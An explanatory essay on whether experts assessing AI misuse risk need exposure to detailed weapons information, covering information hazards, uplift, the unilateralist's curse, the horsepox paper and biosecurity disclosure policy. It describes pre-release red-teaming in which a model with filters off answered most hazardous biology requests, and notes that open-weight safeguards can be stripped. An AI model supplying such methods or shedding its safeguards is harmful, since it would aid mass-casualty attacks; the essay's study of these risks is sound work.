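# Whether expertise on AI risk requires exposure to detailed harm information

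## What is detailed harm information, and who works with it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk assessment means judging what harm AI systems could do, how likely that harm is and what might prevent it. Part of the work concerns people who misuse AI models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to help them kill large numbers of people with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or by attacking computer systems. The technical knowledge that would help assessors judge these risks is often knowledge that an attacker would also want.

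Suppose a health ministry gives an analyst a month to assess whether a new AI model makes a biological attack more likely. The developer has published a safety summary with a few pages on biology, and it shares a longer version with a short list of people. Scientific journals have published many papers on dangerous pathogens, some of which describe laboratory methods explicitly. She could also question the model herself. All of these sources would teach her something, but at some point she would have material that could help someone carry out an attack. She has to decide what to read without knowing what she would learn from it.

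### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside false information, though it also does damage. The definition is broad enough to cover both a burglar who learns when a family will be out and an enemy who obtains the plans of a weapon.

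Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the way the information travels, and three of his types matter most for weapons. A data hazard lies in specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard needs no such content: the bare thought that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer requires, and proof that somebody has done it is more useful still. An attention hazard arises even when the facts are already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has a long search ahead, and anyone who points at the most potent options shortens it. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, cites the poisoning of Tylenol, a painkiller, in its notes on the subject. The crime had been feasible for a long time, and a run of cases came once the news had publicised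 it. (Bostrom's other three types are template hazards, where people copy an example; signalling hazards, where an act of communication gives away something about the sender; and evocation hazards, where a vivid telling stirs up what a dry one would not.)

How hazardous a piece of information is depends partly on who gets it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that only something like a state could use perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Nonlinear's notes also distinguish bad actors from careless ones, who pursue a dangerous idea without wishing to hurt anybody. Lewis and colleagues conclude that no clear line separates biological information that is useful only for harm from the rest.

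Detailed harm information is a narrower category, limited to specific technical content that would help a person carry out a mass-casualty attack. Most of it falls under what Bostrom calls data hazards. The general fact that such an attack is possible does not count, even where that fact is an idea hazard. Exposure means reading, producing or handling detailed harm information. Producing it counts because an analyst may work out a way past some obstacle from harmless sources, and she then has the same problem as someone who read the solution in a restricted file. Bostrom says that people who get a good idea feel tempted to share it, and he lists a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which possessing a secret makes someone a target.

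### Five levels of detail

Information about a harm can range from "this could happen" to a set of instructions. Arguments about exposure often go wrong because the two sides have different amounts of detail in mind. Five levels are enough to distinguish them, illustrated here with forged banknotes as a harmless parallel.

| Level | What a reader learns | The parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | That a certain kind of harm can happen | People can forge banknotes |
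| Scenario | Who might do it and roughly how | A small gang prints notes and spends them in busy shops |
| Hardest steps | Where most attempts would fail, and why | Suitable paper is harder to come by than a good printer |
| Methods | Ways past those obstacles | Techniques for imitating the paper |
| Procedure | Instructions a person could follow from start to finish | The whole job, with materials, settings and order of work |

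Methods and procedure are detailed harm information under any definition, but possibility and scenario, which newspapers print, are not. Information about the hardest steps is harder to classify. It doesn't explain how to overcome them, but it can help both attackers and defenders decide where to spend their time and money. Lewis and colleagues argue that when a project needs several pieces of information, the hardest piece to discover carries the greatest hazard, and that this piece may be tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by practice, rather than an experimental result.

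How dangerous information is depends on what the attacker lacks, as well as on how detailed it is. A trained team that lacks ideas may gain more from an attack scenario than from a procedure, which it could write itself. A lone novice would probably gain more from the procedure.

Existing rules draw roughly these lines, but they differ on the cases in between. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to give "detailed, actionable steps" towards large-scale harm, whatever reason the user offers. Where information also has legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and "strategic insights" that could raise the risk. A model may therefore confirm that a virus is on the US government's list of regulated pathogens, but must refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous quantity of it. The ban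 on strategic insights seems to cover the hardest steps as well.

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, covers what people, rather than models, should disclose. The Forum recommends publishing a safety test's research question, general methods and main findings. In-depth methods and full threat models should go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, and specific weaknesses in a model only to those who need to act on them. The Forum adds that even a main finding might be too sensitive to publish if it confirmed a particular new biological threat.

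Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) draw a third line in *BioTIER*, a test of which biology questions AI models refuse. Their first category is a tiny set of catastrophic topics that models should refuse to discuss with general users and developers should leave out of training data. The second is laboratory knowledge with notable potential for misuse, which they would open to verified scientists. Models should always answer questions about everything else, including high-level or commonly known facts about risky subjects. Under this scheme, the analyst may talk freely about possibility and, for the most part, about scenarios, but her access to methods depends on who she is.

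### Threat models and uplift

A threat model is an account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and which steps are hardest. The hardest steps matter to assessors because an attack fails if any step fails. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a certain kind of attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three and a 5% chance of completing the fourth. If the steps are independent, the attacker has about a 3.6% chance of completing all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05). An AI model that made one of the easy steps certain would raise that to about 4%, while one that doubled the chance at the hard step to 10% would raise it to about 7.3%. An analyst who knows that a model "helps with biology" but not which step is hardest cannot tell these two cases apart.

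This help is called uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. If 20 in 100 novices complete a task with a search engine and 30 in 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points, however impressive the model's answers look. Leading developers have built their safety policies around this idea. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), their published frameworks typically contain slight variations on one threshold, whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

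The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that leading models matched or exceeded experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had already outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The gap had widened by November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. That model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, excluding questions it refused, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). By then, several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices build biological weapons. Test scores do not measure uplift, which is how much a model improves what people can do in practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez,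 Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models of that time had often given the novices wrong advice, though models from 2026 did better.

Even if the analyst avoids the details, a model that can already discuss the methods still can, and only safeguards keep its users from getting them. And if experts get about one question in five right on such a test, a month's reading would hardly equip her to tell a sound answer from a merely plausible one.

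### Four jobs

Experts on AI risk do quite different kinds of work. Most of it is estimating the likelihood of harm, testing models, building safeguards or making policy.

To estimate how likely an attack is and how far AI changes the odds, the analyst seems to need to know only which steps most people fail at and whether the model helps with them. She does not obviously need to know how to perform those steps. But somebody has to establish that the model helps, and Bengio and colleagues identify getting from demonstrated capability to an estimate of risk as the main gap in the evidence. Turner (2026), who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, devotes most of a review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, to the same gap.

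Testers appear to need to know harmful methods in detail, because they have to judge whether a model's answers are correct. On 26 October 2026, three weeks before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, received access to several versions of the model, including one without any biological safeguards. Its staff ran sets of difficult questions with known answers, gave the model multi-step tasks to complete alone, and had virologists question it by hand. In one category of hazardous requests, a version with its outer filters switched off refused only 2.1% of the time. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. Someone at SecureBio had to know enough to write those requests and assess the responses.

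The requirement seems even higher for building safeguards. A filter that blocks working procedures has to recognise them, even when they are disguised, and it seems that its designer must too. Employers hire on that assumption. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) describes a post at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for a policy manager covering chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. The Jerusalem Post adds that candidates needed at least five years' experience in defence against such weapons, and knowledge of dirty bombs. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that Anthropic also wants safety analysts who can think like someone trying to evade detection. Job advertisements are evidence of what companies believe the work requires, but companies may overestimate this. Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists with doctorates write the 542 questions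 in their test, which then went through three rounds of expert review. But the test records only whether a model refuses or answers, so nobody had to write out the dangerous answers to score it.

Policy work seems to require the least technical detail. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) calls for more than voluntary safeguards, including clear triggers for government action before a crisis. An official can write such a trigger from a scenario. The developers' common threshold, significant help to people with limited expertise, contains no technical detail. The official has a harder job later, when deciding whether to believe a company's report that its model has not crossed the threshold.

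Whether expertise on AI risk requires exposure to detailed harm information therefore has to be considered separately for each job. We need to know the lowest level of detail at which a person can do the job well and, if the job depends on more detailed facts, whether that person must see them or someone else can. The answer may differ between the two tasks the health ministry has given its analyst. Her estimate seems to require information about the hardest steps, while her advice to the minister seems to require only a scenario.

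## Why do specialists withhold the details?

Many specialists in biological risk avoid sharing detailed harm information, and some advise colleagues not to go looking for it. They reason that an analyst who withholds information can still publish it later, but can't undo its publication.

Trying to withdraw information after it has been published can make things worse. Lewis and colleagues observe that publicly arguing over whether a paper should have been published draws attention to it and shows attackers which approaches worry experts most. The danger may also grow with time. Scientists put the smallpox virus's genome online before anyone could build such a virus from its sequence, and Crawford, Adamson and Ladish cite this as a case of safe information that later technology made hazardous.

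A single malicious reader may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva, published an especially stark version of this argument: once scientists publicly identify a virus as capable of causing a pandemic, more than a thousand people will be able to assemble it, and one person with a list of such viruses could start several pandemics. The estimate depends on how much practical skill the work takes, which specialists dispute.

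Warnings can do harm too. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, cite a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, add that al-Qaeda then took its methods from scientific journals and set up a rudimentary laboratory, though the attack it planned never happened. They treat the case as evidence that open publication can give attackers a blueprint. The case is also some evidence that a blueprint alone is not enough to carry out an attack.

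Defenders can often manage with less detail than attackers. An attacker has to make every step of one method work, whereas cleaner indoor air, good protective equipment and quickly adaptable vaccines work against many threats. Detail is also harder to act on in biology than in computing, where a programmer who learns of a flaw can usually fix it. Bakerlee and Alexanian bet that decisions about priorities rarely depend on the mechanism of some speculative future threat. They base this on their own experience, but Bakerlee has done academic research in the life sciences, so he may find the details dispensable partly because he already knows so much. Their bet also doesn't cover the design of safeguards.

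Bakerlee and Alexanian also try to estimate the harm of early disclosure. In their example, one undiscovered weapon design accounts for 5% of all catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years, and everyone will learn of it in ten years anyway. Publishing it today would mean 30 years of exposure instead of 20, so the risk from that design would grow by half. They describe this as an extra 2.5 percentage points of risk, but on their assumptions it is 2.5% of the total, so a 10% chance of catastrophe would become 10.25%. Even this smaller increase is a lot of harm for one person to cause by publishing early.

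### Choosing who benefits

Secrecy also causes harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not stop. They withheld its genetic sequence, so few other groups could work on a treatment. Withholding the sequence also delayed the discovery of a mistake. When other laboratories eventually obtained the organism and tested the toxin, their results contradicted the original claims, including the one about antitoxins.

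Lewis and colleagues use this case to argue for disclosing information in whichever way most disadvantages attackers relative to defenders, rather than placing every decision on a single scale from openness to secrecy. That may mean telling only the people who can develop a countermeasure, checking who gets access, or publishing a result without pointing out how someone could misuse it.

Whether to share a detail depends on who the attackers are likely to be. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably know the easy facts already, so sharing those facts mostly helps defenders. A large number of unskilled attackers, however, may never have come up with even an easy insight themselves. This second case is often the relevant one for AI misuse, because a common threshold among AI developers concerns people with limited expertise. Some disclosures also increase one threat while reducing another.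 Lewis and colleagues give the example of research on how bird flu might come to spread between mammals. Publishing the mutations could help an attacker, but withholding them makes it harder to spot a natural strain that is acquiring them.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several people often know the same dangerous fact, and any of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this leads to too much disclosure even when everyone means well.

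Suppose ten researchers know of a finding that would do more harm than good if it came out. Each decides alone whether to disclose it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging disclosure safe. The finding stays private only if all ten judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the chance that somebody discloses it is about 40%. In general, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each person's chance of error and N is the number of people. At the same error rate, it is 64% with 20 people and 92% with 50.

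The most optimistic person in this example ends up deciding for everyone, even though nobody is reckless or selfish. An eleventh researcher would raise the chance of release by about three percentage points, because anyone who learns the details could release them. That is a reason to limit exposure as well as publication.

The 40% figure assumes that the ten make their mistakes independently. If they had all read the same reassuring briefing, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and if they always were, the chance would fall to 5%. If their mistakes were independent but they published only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a wrongful disclosure would be about three in a million. Real groups share blind spots, so their risk would be much higher, but a vote would still stop a lone optimist from publishing.

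Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone hold back enough to offset the group's bias toward acting. They might defer to existing laws or customs, hold a vote, or guess how a vote would go. Guessing matters for hazardous information because, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, consulting others can mean telling them the disputed information.

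Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own principle, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes a much more favourable view of such people. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that the successes may be more memorable than the failures. Ellsberg's leak is also a poor guide to whether specialists should publish details about weapons, because it told citizens what their government was doing, whereas a method for making a pathogen gives most readers nothing they can use.

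By the same arithmetic, giving many people a veto can lead to too much secrecy. If each of ten reviewers can veto a useful paper, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, at least one will block it about 40% of the time.

### The horsepox paper

In 2016 a team under the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta synthesised horsepox virus from scratch. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century before it was eradicated. The team wanted a safer smallpox vaccine, and a pharmaceutical company paid for the work. Lentzos (2018) recounts in *How do we control dangerous biological research?* that two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. A committee at the publisher had decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

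Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency*, notes that several journals may refuse a paper but only one has to accept it, which is the feature that best fits the unilateralist's curse. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, applies the curse to the experiment itself. If 100 well-meaning scientists each consider making the virus, all 100 must decide against it to prevent it from being made.

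The horsepox case does not fit the unilateralist's curse perfectly. Lentzos does not say that the two journals had security concerns. Noyce and Evans (2018) write in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that they had their university's approvals and a legal review, and that four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper. The curse explains how one permissive decision can override many cautious ones, but showing that the permissive decision was wrong requires separate evidence.

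Inglesby argues that the main risk from the horsepox synthesis came from the published information rather than from any laboratory accident, and that the team could have studied its vaccine without publishing the method. Noyce and Evans reply that talented scientists could already have extracted the knowledge from earlier papers. They add that the work still requires advanced training, because published methods omit details familiar to experts. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, likewise concluded that such experiments would remain technically challenging after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker.

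These positions differ less than they seem to. The paper helped people who had enough training to follow the method but not enough experience to work it out themselves, so the risk depends on how many such people there are. An expert team may not have needed the paper, and a novice could not have used it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) blames the press as well as the paper, because news coverage explained the implications to people who would never have read a virology journal.

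US rules on dangerous research would not have required a review of the horsepox experiment. According to Lentzos, the rules covered only government-funded work, and horsepox was not on their list of pathogens. Inglesby concludes that oversight should come before an experiment starts or receives funding, because many people have already seen the results by the time they are published.

### RAND's procedure

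Atanda and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, designed their framework to start that early. They wrote it for RAND's biosecurity centre, which had to decide what to publish.

While drafting a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a form, usually in less than half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to reveal a new kind of information hazard, create a new instance of a known kind or make an existing one worse. A researcher who answers "no" can skip the other questions about hazards. Otherwise she describes the information, the harm it might cause, who might exploit it and how severe the result could be. She also proposes precautions and lists the project's benefits, including those that would be lost if she dropped it. Managers then decide whether the work should go ahead, and can convene a review board of internal and external experts.

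If they approve the project, the team completes a longer form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the halfway point. By then the researchers should have a better idea of what they are likely to find. They score the likelihood of harm from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), and the consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The framework combines each set of answers into one score, and a five-by-five grid converts the two scores into a risk group.

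| Risk group | Should the research proceed? | What happens to the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | No restriction |
| Intermediate | Yes | Publish without hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Yes | Share only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | No | There are none to release |

A project with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2, for instance, falls into the intermediate group. Managers use the grid as a guide and also weigh the written answers and the project's benefits. The team completes both forms again at the end of the project, before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

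Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same category, a weakness that matters most when the potential harm is severe. If an event would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at the lower probability and 10,000 at the higher. They recommend calculating the risk directly for severe but unlikely events. The forms also create a risk, because a careful description of what an attacker could do with a finding is itself sensitive. And because all decisions stay inside the centre, the framework can stop RAND from being the one willing publisher but cannot restrain anyone else.

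### Advice for newcomers

Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote guidance for people with no review board to consult, and an introductory biosecurity course uses an adapted version for its students. They ask newcomers not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm, to use well-known historical examples and to concentrate on defences that work against many threats. They also ask newcomers to consult others before acting, to kindly steer conversations away from hazards and to ask for help.

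Their list of safe topics includes an imaginary virus that kills 99% of the people it infects, provided students don't speculate about the biology that would make it so lethal. Students may also say that some companies sell synthetic DNA without adequately checking orders, but a list of those companies would be hazardous. In terms of the five levels above, students may discuss possibility and scenario, but may not even point to a weak spot.

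Bakerlee and Alexanian generally discourage even small, trusted groups from brainstorming threats, because it is hard to know whom to trust. They cite Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed every check and sold secrets to Moscow. They are more favourable to people who test AI models for dangerous biological knowledge, because this work can lead to specific security improvements and mostly examines whether AI makes known routes to harm easier, rather than looking for new ones. They concede that their advice makes the field harder for newcomers to understand.

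### What the law allows

Reading some material can also be a crime. Section 58 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The section does not mention intent to use the information. A later amendment, which Better Regulation's *Obtaining or viewing material over the internet* reproduces, extends the offence to viewing such material online.

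The current text of the *Terrorism Act 2000* gives a defence to anyone with a reasonable excuse, such as having had no reason to believe that a document contained such information, working as a journalist or doing academic research. If the analyst works for a British health ministry, the journalism and research examples don't cover her. The list is not exhaustive, so official work may well qualify, but she would be wise to get written authorisation before she starts. The University of Edinburgh's *Counter terrorism and security* page very strongly advises staff and students who need terrorism-related material to obtain ethics approval first and to use the university's secure storage.

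Sharing technical details can fall under export controls, which apply to knowledge as well as goods. The UK's controls cover technology on official lists and exports with a worrying end use or a sanctioned destination, according to the government's guidance *Export controls applying to academic research*. Basic scientific research and material in the public domain are exempt, and the government says it does not aim to vet scientific papers. But its general guide, *Export controls*, describes further controls on transferring technology for use in weapons of mass destruction, even within the UK. These override the exemptions, according to the University of Warwick's page *Activities Subject to Export Control*.

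The exemption for public material is narrower than it sounds. The University of Liverpool warns its researchers that intending to publish a paper does not place it in the public domain, so sending controlled technology abroad for peer review requires a licence. Imperial College London says material is not public if readers must register for it or if only certain people have access. Experts in different countries who share a restricted file could therefore need a licence for content they could exchange freely if it were already public. Publishing the file to escape the rules might be a criminal offence, according to Imperial.

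### When the information is already available

Withholding details may achieve little if they are already in a library or if an AI model can supply them. Noyce and Evans made the point about libraries in the case of horsepox. The point about AI has become stronger as models have come to outscore most experts on tests of virology knowledge. Lewis and colleagues accept the principle behind both points, since they judge information by how much it adds to what is already widely available.

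One reply is that delay is valuable even when disclosure is inevitable. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, although the idea seemed obvious to others once they heard it. A second person who reveals a hazard may also reach readers the first did not.

More importantly, public facts are more useful to an attacker when collected in one place than when scattered. Gathering and selecting them shortens the attacker's search, as with Bostrom's attention hazards, and an expert's endorsement removes doubt about whether they are true. Inglesby thought it unwise for the horsepox paper to set out the whole process in a single article, even if it was no great technical advance. Details should therefore count as "already public" only if they are public in the same form and the likely attacker could easily find and recognise them.

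AI weakens this reply, because a capable model can gather and select the information itself. An expert who withheld her own summary would protect very little if the model had no safeguards, but if the safeguards work, her summary could give away what they block. An expert's endorsement is harder to replace. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2025 often gave novices wrong advice, and a novice who cannot tell good advice from bad gains a great deal from an expert who can. That advantage will shrink as models become more reliable. Until then, a tester's record of which answers were correct may be more dangerous than the answers themselves.

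## What does avoiding the details cost?

Secrecy keeps dangerous details from attackers, but also from people who could use them to correct a mistake, choose between projects or stop a suspicious order of DNA. Biosecurity specialists describe these drawbacks frankly in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, which collects eleven replies to a question about managing information hazards. The specialists were all mid-career or senior and worked in government, grant-making, universities and companies. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, picked people it considered trustworthy, so the replies show what some specialists think but not how common their views are.

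Four of the eleven experts (3, 5, 7 and 9) mainly want more openness, and four others lean towards caution. Expert 1 would stop publicising the genetic sequences of new potential pandemic pathogens, although an influential American report recommended in 2004 that all pathogen sequences be public. Expert 8 is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it. Expert 10 asks whether sharing something is necessary to inspire action, and whether the listener has the power to act and can be discreet. Expert 11 would disclose things publicly only when absolutely necessary, and recalls that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. The remaining three mostly want people to fit what they share to the audience or the goal. Complaints about secrecy come from the cautious group too, since Expert 8 also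 finds it irritating when people can't talk about important issues.

### Mistakes that nobody finds

A careful threat model can rest on a false belief about a single step. Expert 4 thinks people who are wrong have usually just missed something that nobody has pointed out to them. Someone who knows the step could correct the mistake in a minute, but only if she sees the threat model.

Suppose each reader has a 10% chance of noticing a particular mistake. Three readers then have about a 27% chance of catching it, ten have a 65% chance and thirty have a 96% chance. But adding readers also makes it more likely that one of them will wrongly release the document, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each reader has a 5% chance of doing so, going from three readers to ten raises the chance of release from 14% to 40%. Whether the extra readers are worth that risk depends on what the document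 contains, because releasing general reasoning about who might attack, and why, would do little harm, while releasing laboratory methods could do a great deal.

These figures apply only if readers miss things independently. Expert 3 thinks the field relies too much on small groups of people from very similar backgrounds, who will tend to miss the same things. Adding one engineer or social scientist might therefore help as much as adding several more biologists.

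Expert 7 suspects that other people's hidden threat models contain severe mistakes. The evidence is indirect. The people who hold the secrets make too many errors to deserve so much trust in the areas where Expert 7 knows enough to check their reasoning. Nobody without access can confirm or refute the suspicion. The botulinum toxin case is better documented, because other laboratories overturned the original claims once they could test the organism.

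People who favour secrecy can reply that a mistaken threat model does limited damage if the response to it is broad, such as cleaner indoor air. That is a good answer for someone choosing between defences, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether an AI model is safe to release, because that decision depends on which steps the model makes easier.

### Deference to people nobody can check

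People who cannot examine an argument have to judge it by who is making it. According to Expert 7, a small number of people in biosecurity have used concerns about information hazards to gain a great deal of power and influence. Expert 7 likes most of them and keeps their secrets, but is usually unimpressed by those secrets. A trivial secret can give its holder as much authority as an important one, because the people who would notice that it is trivial have not heard it. Expert 7 says the resulting status hierarchies are very unhealthy and that junior staff suffer most.

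In 2023 a researcher made a similar complaint on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members work on preventing catastrophic pandemics. The researcher argued that newcomers cannot learn which information is hazardous by watching senior people, because senior people disagree about it. Senior people also cannot easily explain their judgements publicly, because the explanation might spread the hazardous information. They could explain in private, but the researcher said that one large grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, controlled almost all the routes into the field and that its staff had very little time. As a result, the researcher said, newcomers deferred to senior people without understanding their reasons.

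The researcher quoted a colleague who described the result as a "gospel" of approved projects. People repeatedly asked this colleague whether they worked on protective equipment or germicidal ultraviolet light, as if those were the only options. The researcher had also started working on protective equipment out of deference, with funding from Open Philanthropy. The post proposed a clearer manual, a trusted person newcomers could text with questions, and a private forum with controlled membership.

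Alexanian, who wrote the guidance for newcomers with Bakerlee, replied that they had written it partly because newcomers were most likely to feel stuck, intimidated or forced into deference. She listed objections that people she respected might make. Some would prefer explicit community-wide rules to tactful conversations between individuals. More cautious people might think the guidance itself drew attention to hazards, while less cautious people might think it encouraged secrecy and deference. She also accepted that it left out many common situations. The researcher had pointed out that it was meant for reading groups and did not cover blog posts, shared documents or conversations with chatbots.

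Her answer addresses part of the complaint. With written guidance, a newcomer does not have to ask a senior person every time, but still cannot check whether the line is in the right place.

In another reply, the head of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, a smaller funder, thought that information hazards were only one of many reasons for the field's opacity. Writing things up takes time, frankness can upset donors, and organisations worry about their public image. Similarly, Expert 8 says that governments usually avoid accusing other countries of having biological weapons programmes because they want to work with those countries later. Organisations could reduce these kinds of secrecy without making an attack any easier.

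### Priorities without a threat model

Expert 7 finds it very hard to set priorities without "a detailed model of what your job actually is". The forum critique gave two examples. One was choosing between work on biological risk and work on AI risk, which depends on how likely each kind of catastrophe is. The other was whether to stockpile powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask or hood. At $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population (80 million people) would cost $40 billion. They last about five years, so the stockpile would cost $8 billion a year before storage. A government can hardly judge whether that is good value if the people recommending it will not describe the threat.

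Someone who works on policy replied that advocates should use the least hazardous argument that supports a proposal. Natural pandemics are enough to justify stockpiling basic protective equipment, and the risk of laboratory accidents is enough to justify better equipment. Only a few proposals need an argument about deliberate attacks with engineered viruses. This is sensible advice for winning support, but it does not settle how much to buy. An official who has heard only about natural viruses cannot tell whether to spend the fortieth billion if the case for it rests on an engineered one.

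Companies that make synthetic DNA have to assess whether an order could become part of a weapon. Expert 5 says their staff can ask the government for help, but the government gives them only some of the sequences it believes may be dangerous. A company could therefore supply a sequence that officials know to be harmful, because nobody had told its staff to look for it. Expert 5 complains that the government treats the people who police the step from digital sequence to physical DNA as "untrusted third parties", and thinks this is probably the best argument against worrying so much about information hazards.

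The government has reason to be cautious, because a complete list would tell an attacker what officials fear most, and any company that received it could leak it. But a government can vet the recipients, as it does with other secrets, and screeners cannot recognise an order for something they have never heard of. The incomplete list is also only one of the system's gaps. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported in early 2026 that US law did not require anyone to screen DNA orders.

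### Disciplines that stay outside

When Expert 3 started working in biosecurity, even defining the problem was surprisingly difficult because people were unwilling to spell it out. That deters anyone who has a choice of problems to work on. Expert 3 has met many early-career researchers who worried that their own work could be misused but did not know that a field existed to deal with this, or did not know the right people to help them enter it. The forum critique quoted a professor who was broadly sympathetic to the movement but could not understand how its members expected to solve a problem without discussing its nature.

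Expert 9 would bring ethicists, biosecurity specialists and public policy experts into discussions that researchers now have among themselves. A biologist may know what a pathogen can do but not how a ministry buys vaccines or why a group would choose one weapon over another. Expert 9 decided to draw attention to the synthesis of horsepox because addressing the danger from related viruses required political action and money, which secrecy would not have produced.

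Similar problems arise when researchers must qualify for access to data or AI tools. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) describes proposals to restrict sensitive datasets and biological AI models to vetted researchers. Some experts fear that badly designed restrictions would hold back scientists in poorer settings, who rely on open-source software to study disease.

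Expert 11 agrees that biosecurity needs more experts but would approach selected people rather than build a mass movement. This limits the spread of hazardous information, but it works only if those choosing the people already know which disciplines they lack. Expert 2 suggests a more practical remedy, which is to give academics clear guidelines and channels for reporting dangerous findings. A government employee can pass such a finding to someone with the power to act on it, but an academic often has no safe way to do so.

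### Estimates that are too high or too low

Someone who hears that the evidence is alarming but secret may assume the worst or dismiss the warning. Expert 5 worries more about the first reaction, because stories in which one person builds a weapon in a garage and kills a billion people appeal to anyone who wants to do that. In reality, this would take years of expensive work, with a high chance of failure or arrest. Expert 5 therefore thinks that discussing the obstacles more would deter attackers. This is plausible for a lone novice, but a determined group might use the same account as a list of problems to solve.

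Expert 3 has seen the second reaction, in which secrecy leads to resentment and "some degree of ridicule". An essayist who doubts that biology is likely to cause human extinction asked senior effective altruists, including biosecurity specialists, what they were afraid of, and they declined to give details. They also rejected a suggestion to take their concerns to a government health agency, or even the CIA, for an independent opinion. One of them understood why the essayist could not believe them and was content to leave the essayist unconvinced.

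Past attacks provide little evidence for correcting either mistake. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, whereas computer security specialists have a huge sample of successes and failures. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people from using biological weapons. Cautious specialists can fairly reply that an underinformed public is tolerable if the officials who make decisions know more, but those officials answer to the public and have to explain why they are spending its money.

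### "Propaganda or Science"

All these problems appeared in a dispute about AI in late 2023. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release this way, partly because they might make it easier for non-experts to obtain biological weapons.

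A pseudonymous critic responded with *Propaganda or Science*, a long post that followed up the paper's citations on biological risk. The critic proposed two tests for evidence of danger:

- **Substitution.** The model must provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, such as from the internet or a textbook.
- **Blockers.** A lack of that information must be a significant part of what stops people from building a weapon. The main obstacle to an atomic bomb, for instance, is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone.

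If missing knowledge accounted for only 0.1% of the difficulty, the critic argued, a model could remove no more than that 0.1%.

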